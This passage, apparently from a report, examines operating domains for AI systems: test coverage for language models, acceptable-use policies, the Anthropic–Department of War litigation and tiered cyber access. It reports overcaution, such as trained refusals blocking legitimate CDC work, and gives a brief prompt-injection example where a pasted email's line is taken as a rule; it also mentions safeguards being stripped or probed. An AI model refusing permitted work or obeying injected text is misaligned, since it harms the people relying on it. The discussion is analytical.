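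Even testing every combination in the grid would miss some cases. For the two speeds in the example, the shortest gap at which the careful driver avoids a crash is about 16.5 metres, which falls between two grid values. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites research in which a grid missed cases more critical than any it contained. A grid can also waste effort, since in 550 of the 1,000 cut-ins the other car is at least as fast as the automated one, and the gap closes only if the other car brakes. The grid also leaves out anything that nobody made a parameter, such as a low sun. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that the usual systematic ways of picking values don't establish how much coverage is meaningful.

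### The size of the input space

Language models have a very large number of possible inputs, but this alone may not explain why they are hard to test. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so a prompt of 20 tokens can take about 10¹⁰⁰ forms.

But a camera image has far more possible forms than that. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, each between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images is a 1 followed by about 7.2 million zeros. Automated cars can still be tested, so a large input space does not by itself rule out testing.

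Driving scenarios are tractable because a few physical quantities generate the camera images. Nearly all possible images are random speckle that no camera will record. When another vehicle cuts in, the camera image depends mainly on the road, the light, the weather, and the vehicles' positions and speeds, and a simulator can turn these values into pictures. The same quantities determine whether the car passes the test, because a collision depends on where the vehicles are.

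Text inputs, like driving scenes, have underlying causes. Most of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts are gibberish, and a sensible one depends on who is writing, what they want and what they already know. But what people want can't be placed on a scale as speed and distance can. There is no midpoint, for example, between a question about a tenancy agreement and a request for a poem. It may also be impossible to tell the causes from the text. A nurse and a worried patient can type identical questions about a blood test, whereas a car 20 metres ahead looks different from one 60 metres ahead. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for features of the text itself that could serve as parameters, as speed and distance do for driving.

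### Grids of tasks and scales of difficulty

In 2022, researchers at Stanford organised their benchmark HELM by task, domain and language. One combination might be answering questions about medicine in English. This helped them see what was missing, such as question answering in neglected English dialects.

A cell in such a grid is much less specific than a concrete driving scenario. Fixing three values in the cut-in produces one test, but "medical questions in English" includes both how long a cold lasts and how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. Results can vary widely even within one subject. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a set of mathematics problems in which the overall score was 54%, but scores for individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%.

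The closest thing text has to physical quantities is a set of 18 scales from *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). Each scale measures one demand of a question, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the question is. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written instructions, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of five people.

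Zhou and colleagues then placed 15 language models on the same scales. An ability of 4 means a model should get half the questions at level 4 right. One small DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It got 90.5% right on a set of school mathematics problems typically at level 2, but only 13.3% on olympiad problems at about level 4 or 5.

They also trained software to predict from the ratings whether a given model would answer a question correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the software rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 81% for kinds of task that weren't in the training data, and to 75% for entire benchmarks that weren't. In an earlier version of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) attributed the decline partly to gaps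 in their data, because 63 tasks can't fill a space with so many dimensions. Six levels on each of 18 scales give about 100 trillion combinations.

This is good evidence that text has useful axes, at least for questions with checkable answers. The scales measure how hard a question is, but a safety engineer also needs to know how much harm a wrong answer could do. The question about paracetamol is easy, yet a wrong answer to it could be dangerous. Zhou and colleagues encourage other researchers to add scales for safety.

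### Coverage by factors, concepts and meaning

Other researchers have applied combinatorial testing directly to models by altering inputs in controlled ways. When testing a model with questions about pictures, for example, a tester might alter both the picture and the wording of the question. *M³-Test* (2026) explains that the guarantees of such a test set depend on how the tester divides the factors.

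Suppose a tester can alter the picture and the wording in five ways each, at four strengths, which gives 20 versions of each. If the tester treats the picture version and the wording version as two factors, covering every pair of values takes 400 tests. If kind and strength of alteration are separate factors, there are four factors, and covering every pair takes only 25 tests. The tester could report full coverage of pairs either way, although the first approach takes 16 times as many tests.

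Testers can also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) proposes grouping prompts by their embeddings and checking that the tests reach every group. Spreading tests out seems to help. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025), researchers always ran the test farthest from those they had already run, and found more failures for the same budget on 46 prompt templates (prompts with blanks to fill in).

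Full coverage is harder to define. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (2025) deals with chatbots that answer from a set of documents, so a tester can look for groups of documents that no test question covers. A general chatbot has no such set to compare the tests with.

Inputs that are close together in an embedding may also need different responses. "Can I take ibuprofen with my vitamin tablets?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" are nearly the same sentence, but the second needs a warning. The benchmark study *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) acknowledges that its coverage argument assumes the embedding captures the similarity that matters for the ability being tested.

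Bohacek and colleagues describe text inputs by the features they activate inside a model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They measured how strongly ten common benchmarks activated each of more than 45,000 features in one model. The benchmarks concentrated on a small number of concepts, including English Premier League football. One of the least covered concepts was keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role play, which matters for safety. The benchmarks missed 314 concepts altogether. A developer could use these results to fill gaps in a test set, but the method can't reveal a missing concept that the autoencoder hasn't learned.

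### Domains built from recorded data

Even with agreed axes, somebody has to decide where the edge of the domain runs. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose drawing it from records when experts can't write down the whole ODD. Their method has five steps:

1. Each recorded condition becomes a point, with one coordinate for each parameter, such as altitude or speed.
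2. The software places a bell-shaped curve over each point. The curve has the value 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. It is wider where the points lie close together.
3. For any new condition, the software subtracts each curve's value from 1, multiplies the results together and subtracts the product from 1. If two nearby points give 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest give practically nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
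4. If engineers have labelled some conditions as outside the domain, the software narrows the curves that contribute most to their scores until those conditions score below a set limit.
5. A condition counts as inside if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using valid records that they held back, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share, such as 10%.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried this on two parts of an experimental system for preventing collisions between aircraft, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal. They knew the true domains, so they could check the results. With a threshold set for 10%, more than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it recognised only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside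 the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of either, though wrongly rejecting a condition is safer than wrongly accepting one.

The method assumes that engineers have already chosen numerical parameters and that somebody has labelled which records belong in the domain. Christensen and colleagues have not tested it on conditions that shift after development. They also warn that it finds where the data are dense, which is not necessarily where the system is safe. If the records include an unsafe condition that nobody has labelled as outside the domain, the method keeps that condition in the domain.

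A developer who applied the method to chat logs would first need to represent each conversation as coordinates. Embeddings could supply these, but they usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In a test with sparse data and only five dimensions, the overlap between the method's domain and the true one was at most 3% with the standard curve width and up to 59% with another. The developer would also have to label the conversations, since the logs include requests for help with fraud as well as questions about recipes, and this would involve making most of the decisions that a domain is supposed to record.

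### Why text fits a grid badly

Driving engineers describe scenarios in a shared vocabulary of scenery, environmental conditions and other traffic. Testers of language models can describe inputs by HELM's three axes, by 18 scales of difficulty or by 45,000 concepts, and the same tests would get a different coverage figure under each. A standards body could settle this by choosing one of these schemes, but the other difficulties would remain.

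A grid of tests is useful only if each result also holds for similar cases. A car that can handle a gap of 20 metres should handle one of 25 metres at the same speeds, although a car with a learned component may not. A tester has much less reason to expect this with text. "She is allergic to penicillin" and "She is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word but call for opposite advice. A spelling mistake should not change the answer, but sometimes it does. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a small change in how someone sets a task can lead to a very different outcome.

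The meaning of a message can also depend on earlier ones. A driving scenario unfolds over time too, but the current positions and speeds contain most of what matters about the past. A chatbot may need to remember that a user who is now asking about painkillers mentioned a blood thinner 20 messages ago. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) warns that prompts that pass their individual tests may still produce errors when they interact. If a tester sorted messages into 1,000 types, there would be a billion possible sequences of three.

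Finally, text can carry instructions, whereas a driving condition such as rain doesn't change the car's software. A user's message can complete or alter a developer's prompt, and *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) notes that this makes it hard to say where a test case begins and ends. A customer might paste in an email containing the sentence "the refund limit does not apply to this order", and the model might treat it as a rule. Such a sentence could appear in an input with any combination of parameter values.

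For a general-purpose model, parameters help mainly with one of a domain's five functions, defining what to test. They can reveal neglected subjects and help predict which questions a model will get wrong. They don't give the model a reliable way to check whether a request is inside a domain, and they don't determine what it should do at the domain's edge or who is responsible.

### A refund request

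Parameters work much better for a narrow task. *PromptPex* (2025) contrasts chatbots, whose users can often type anything, with prompts built into software, which expect a well-defined input. Suppose that an online shop uses a language model only to handle refunds. The shop refunds any order within 30 days of delivery, and a member of staff must approve amounts over £100. After 30 days, it considers only faulty goods, and staff decide. The tester might choose these values:

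| Parameter | Values to test | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The customer's own, somebody else's, no number given | 3 |
| Days since delivery | 1, 30, 31, 200 | 4 |
| Price | £20, £100, £101 | 3 |
| Reason | Faulty, changed mind, not stated | 3 |
| Already refunded | No, yes | 2 |

This gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations, and 12 well-chosen tests would cover every pair of values. Several values lie just on either side of a limit, where mistakes are likely. *TAI3* (2025), a paper on testing AI agents, sorts the values an agent passes to a tool into valid, invalid and underspecified, and the three kinds of order follow this scheme.

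Customers will still word their requests in endless ways. With 50 wordings of each combination, some of them angry, misspelt or in Polish, the tester would have 10,800 tests. But the shop's policy determines the right action in each test, so a program can mark the results. For example, a customer who changes their mind about a £20 order after 31 days should be refused, however they word the request.

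Written requirements make coverage much easier to measure. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) describes a way to measure how well tests cover the requirements in a prompt that a model has used to generate code. Tests guided by this measure found over 30% more faults than tests guided by the usual code coverage measures.

The refund task also comes close to having a full domain. The hazards are few, mainly paying the wrong person or refusing the right one. The shop's database can confirm the order's owner, delivery date, price and any earlier refund, so the system can check most of its conditions without trusting the customer. It can pass requests at the edge of the domain to staff, and the shop is responsible for the policy. Some difficulties with text remain, because a customer can still claim that a manager has already agreed to the refund, or ask whether a face cream contains nuts. The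 tester still needs an extra, open-ended class for everything that isn't a refund request.

The same exercise is harder for a question about a blood test. A tester could list the iron level, age, sex, pregnancy, medicines and symptoms as parameters. But the person asking may leave out most of them, a public chatbot has no database to look them up in, and nobody has written a policy that specifies the right answer for every combination. A hospital that built an assistant for its own patients could supply many of the missing values from its records and some of the rules from its clinical guidelines.

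## Acceptable-use policies

The online shop in the refund example could write down exactly what its assistant was for, but the company that trained the underlying model usually lists prohibited uses instead. This list, called an acceptable-use policy, is the closest thing most general-purpose models have to a published boundary.

Employers, schools and libraries had acceptable-use policies long before AI companies did. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) thinks one of the best comparisons is the 3D printer, which can also make almost anything. Some public libraries forbid visitors to use their 3D printers to make untraceable guns, sex toys or swastikas.

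### A contract with the user

An acceptable-use policy is legally binding. Of the 30 developers that Klyman surveyed, 15 put their restrictions in the terms of service that users accept when they sign up. Ten had a separate policy document, and five wrote the restrictions into the model's copyright licence.

Many developers also publish a model card, which describes a model and lists its intended and out-of-scope uses. A model card is not an enforceable contract, and licences and terms of service don't generally refer to it. A clinic that uses a model for diagnosis is only going against advice if the model card alone puts diagnosis out of scope, but if the acceptable-use policy prohibits it, the clinic has broken a contract and the developer can cut off its access.

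Developers also have rules for the model's own behaviour. They train it to refuse certain requests, or run a second program that blocks certain answers. Klyman calls this one way of embedding an acceptable-use policy in a model, but the model's rules don't always match the policy. For example, many developers train their models to be polite, but few forbid users from writing something rude.

The policy can also affect how a developer builds the model. OpenAI removed some erotic material from GPT-4's training data because it broke the company's usage policy. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 mistakenly refused harmless requests as violations.

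### What the policies prohibit

Klyman read the 30 policies line by line in 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. The table lists some of them, with the number of policies that named each.

| Prohibited use | Policies naming it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
| Violations of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children | 21 |
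| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |

Klyman counted a restriction only if the policy stated it in nearly the same words, so a general ban on illegal activity did not count as a ban on each crime. The counts therefore show which uses developers chose to name, not everything they prohibited. Nine developers did not mention harm to children, for example, but they were not permitting it.

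Policies also varied widely in detail. Anthropic named 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the start-up Writer 14. A company that switches its product to another supplier's model may therefore find that the new supplier prohibits a use the old one allowed.

The biggest developers still word their rules on health differently. At the end of 2025, OpenAI barred tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic required businesses offering health advice through Claude to have a qualified professional review it. Google banned misleading claims of expertise in health, and Meta's licence for its Llama models banned the unlicensed practice of medicine. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain their own blood test probably breaks none of these rules, although OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt.

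### What a list of exclusions leaves undefined

An acceptable-use policy lists what is prohibited and allows everything else until someone bans it, whereas an operational design domain (ODD) covers only what has been explicitly included.

The difference matters most for uses that nobody foresaw. Suppose someone starts sending a chatbot photographs of wild mushrooms to find out which are safe to eat. If the developer had listed the supported uses, this one would be unsupported until somebody had tested it, whereas a policy that doesn't mention mushrooms allows it immediately. The openpilot driving software had the same problem because its list of exclusions did not rule out a hiking trail.

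A list of exclusions is a reasonable tool against deliberate misuse, since a developer can ban fraud without first anticipating every legitimate use of its model. But the list doesn't address mistakes in permitted uses, such as a wrong answer about whether a mushroom is edible.

Terms that permit a use do not guarantee that the service is fit for it. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as of 6 November 2025. Two people annotated each service's terms using 59 questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them settle disagreements. All six sets of terms restricted users' inputs or outputs. None clearly described the service's features or promised any level of quality, and all six let the provider change the service without notice. Their warranty disclaimers excluded assurances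 about errors and fitness for purpose, whether or not the customer paid.

Developers thus prohibit some uses in these documents and give no assurance about the others. A carmaker doing the same would forbid driving on ice and give no assurance about other conditions. The study covers only consumer terms, and large businesses can sometimes negotiate better ones.

### How developers enforce a policy

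Developers first enforce an acceptable-use policy by training the model to refuse requests that break it. On a service that the developer runs itself, a classifier can also check each request or answer and block or flag it. Staff can then review the account, limit its usage, or close it.

Violations are rare, so wrongly flagged messages far outnumber the real violations a classifier catches, as also happens when a developer tries to count rare uses. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a classifier that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other messages would flag about 2.6 million harmless messages a day, more than any company could have staff read.

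A provider can identify violators more reliably by counting flags per account. If false flags fell at random, fewer than one in 6,000 users who send 100 messages a month would get three or more in that month. A user who sent ten forbidden requests would almost certainly get at least three.

But classifiers wrongly flag some users more often than others. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a security researcher who studies malicious software will set off the classifier repeatedly, and a reviewer may not be able to tell from the text that they are honest. Klyman warns that scrupulous enforcement can shut out researchers and limit beneficial uses. Some developers now verify such users' identities and give them looser limits.

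Outsiders know little about how well acceptable-use policies work. In 2024, Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published reports on malicious users they have caught, and Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it closes. That number can rise because abuse has increased or because detection has improved, and it excludes undetected violations.

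In most places, the law adds little pressure on developers to enforce their policies. According to Klyman, the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but not to enforce them. China has gone further since 2023, requiring providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

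Most of these methods stop working when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. The developer no longer sees the requests and has no account to close. The model may still refuse some requests, but anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing. The licence still applies, so the developer could sue if it learned of a violation. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey released their main model in this way. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, use Meta's Llama 2 licence and so carry its restrictions, but Meta cannot monitor how they are used.

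### Two limits on Claude

A developer can also be unable to see how its model is used when a customer runs it on secure systems, even if the developer has never published the weights. This happened with Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to American national security agencies. The US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025, began using it in March 2025.

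The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the facts of the dispute that followed. The commercial version of Claude has trained refusals, safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. Anthropic also could not read the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was in place. The usage policy for this work was "a purely contractual limit".

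That policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

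Anthropic gave both technical and principled reasons for the limits. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that in surveillance Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei wrote that the limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose.

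An engineer could put the claim about reliability in an ODD, and a better model might one day make the claim outdated. The objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude did the job perfectly.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might endanger national security systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

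Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation came a few days later, in a letter Anthropic received on 4 March. That day, Michael was still emailing Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

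### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The rulings went opposite ways, and it is easy to confuse them.

| | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
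| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Judge Lin found the government's evidence weak. Officials had justified the designation partly by the risk that Anthropic could access deployed models through a "backdoor", but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She noted that the department was free to buy from another supplier, but held that it could not label a company a national security threat for criticising the government.

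The D.C. Circuit decided a different legal question. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted under this law as manipulating its design and operation, whatever the motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions".

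Henderson thought the majority had stretched the law too far. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she believed Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. In her view, the ruling forces a contractor to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued the opposite, apparently by mistake.

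The courts also differed on whether Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract. Judge Lin treated the two bans as contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The majority cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation.

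Both descriptions have some support. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Trained refusals can therefore interfere with legitimate government work, but the episode doesn't show that Claude Gov was trained to enforce the two bans. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

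If the ruling stands, it puts developers that sell to the American government in an awkward position, because a policy that exists only on paper is hard to enforce and one trained into the model may count as manipulation. Safety engineers still have reason to share the majority's concern, since an unexpected refusal that might cause a "critical defense system" to "fail to engage" is a hazard.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. It complained that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic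 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until a court rules otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

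### Who may set the limits

The government argues that officials answerable to voters should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026) makes a milder case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but if it supplies a critical AI system while reserving control over lawful uses, commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do with it.

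Michael made the argument more bluntly on television on 20 November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". His account fits poorly with a report in RedState, which is not hostile to the administration, that Anthropic had allowed the department to use Claude for weapons development.

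Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict its technology case by case. It argued that the people who train a model know best where it fails, and that a supplier may decide what it sells. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

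Anthropic and government officials were partly arguing about different things. Whether Claude can safely control a weapon is a technical question, which orders and votes can't settle. Mass surveillance of citizens is a political issue, and although a software company can decline to take part, it has no special standing to decide for everyone whether the state should do it. Anthropic's policy put both in the same short list, which made it easier for officials to treat a warning about reliability as a political stand.

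The phrase "all lawful uses" doesn't describe a domain either, because many lawful uses are beyond what a model can do well. Without limits from the developer, the department would have to work out for itself where Claude was reliable enough. It has some ability to do this, since it and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Few other customers could do the same, and a patient asking about a blood test certainly couldn't.

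Under UN Regulation 157, a public authority sets the outer limits and the manufacturer declares a domain within them. A similar division might have suited the Pentagon. Congress would have decided on surveillance, and the developer and the department would have used test results to agree on what Claude could be trusted to do.

### The policy against the five functions

An acceptable-use policy does little to narrow the hazard analysis. Engineers designing an automated vehicle for motorways can give pedestrians less weight because barriers and traffic rules keep most of them off the road. A ban on fraud stops only the people who obey it, so the developer still has to analyse fraud. The policy is useful mainly as a list of the misuses that the developer already worries about.

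Testers can use an acceptable-use policy to check that a model refuses forbidden requests and, as Anthropic did with Claude 3, that it doesn't refuse harmless ones. But the policy doesn't specify how well the model should answer permitted questions.

A classifier can partially check whether the system is operating inside its permitted domain. It can recognise a request for a bomb recipe from the words alone. An instruction to summarise 10,000 phone records would be much harder to classify, because it could come from a phone company studying dropped calls or from an agency watching citizens. On Claude Gov, the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see its scores, so nobody at Anthropic would have known whether such a request was inside the permitted domain.

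When a request reaches the edge of what a policy allows, the model usually refuses. For a chatbot, this is often as safe as a car stopping on the hard shoulder, but it may not be when a frightened parent asks what dose of paracetamol is dangerous. In a military operation, a refusal could cost lives. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. He described this as asking for a role in the chain of command. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Even on a charitable reading, a phone call is a poor procedure for the edge of a domain. Regulation 157 specifies what the car does if the driver doesn't respond, but neither side seems to have worked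 out in advance what Claude should do while someone tried to reach the right person.

Acceptable-use policies mainly divide responsibility, but much less evenly than an ODD does between manufacturer and driver. Under the consumer terms that Pandit and colleagues studied, users alone are responsible for ensuring that a model's output meets the provider's rules, and can lose their accounts if it doesn't, though they can't control the model or see how it works. Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. If a court agreed, some of the responsibility would pass back to the developers, but they would still not have specified any use for which they accept responsibility.

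## Limiting who may use a model

A developer that can't control what customers do with a model can still choose its customers. It checks who they are and gives the ones it trusts a more capable or less guarded version. Developers call each level of access a tier. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced most of their tiers in 2026, mainly for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same help.

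### Licensed people

Governments already control some dangerous activities partly by licensing the people who do them. A pilot has to pass a written exam, a flight test and a medical. An American farmer who sprays a "restricted use" pesticide must be certified or supervised by someone who is. Regulators tolerate off-label prescribing in large part because doctors are trained. These licences establish competence as well as identity.

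None of these licences leaves the task completely open, though. A private pilot needs further qualifications to fly an airliner or fly in cloud. The farmer must follow the pesticide's label, which specifies the crop and the dose. Regulators trust licensed people to use their judgement within written limits set by others.

The researcher Toby Shevlane gave the idea its usual name in AI in a 2022 paper, *Structured Access*. He proposed that people use a powerful model through a service the developer controls instead of downloading it. The developer could then limit what they did with it and stop them copying or altering it. OpenAI had already done much of this with its model GPT-3 in 2020, when it used a waiting list to control which businesses got access and reviewed their products before launch.

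### What applicants have to show

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The scheme now governs Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, skills and planned work. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access.

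Anthropic publishes more detail about its requirements. The table shows the three tiers of its *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December 2026. A red team attacks an organisation's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
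| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity, description of the work | Evidence of skill or a security record, such as certificates or past reports | Authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

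An independent researcher applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm applying for Red Team Access may need to have been registered for at least a year, to employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and to supply a redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic therefore checks competence mainly at the higher levels. Even there, a certificate in offensive security shows that someone knows how to break into a computer, but not that they would do so only with permission. Anthropic tries to address this by requiring organisations above Defense Access to attest that they run background checks.

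Limiting who may use a model can also exclude honest applicants for reasons unrelated to skill. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave several such reasons, including the risk that somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Neither company appears to publish how many people apply, how many it refuses, or how often approved users misuse a model. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic says only that high demand is slowing its Red Team reviews.

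### What changes for an approved user

The simplest method is to give a model only to selected users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. In June it announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Most provide critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

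Anthropic then began to sell one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos. Fable will look for flaws in software, but if a user then asks for code that exploits a flaw, classifiers that monitor requests send this one to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. An approved Mythos user can get the stronger model's answer.

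Anthropic introduced the pairing with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and told users whenever Opus took over. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Paid bug hunters spent more than 1,000 hours testing the safeguards without finding a general way round them, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic has since replaced the pair with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

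OpenAI uses two methods, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes. Daybreak Blue, the tier for most defenders, removes the safeguards that screen requests from outside the model. The model's own trained refusals remain. Daybreak Red offers separate models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI measured the difference on a set of advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login:

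| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference on these requests because the model still refuses them. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, which OpenAI did not include in this test. The figures measure only whether a model attempts the job, not whether it does so safely.

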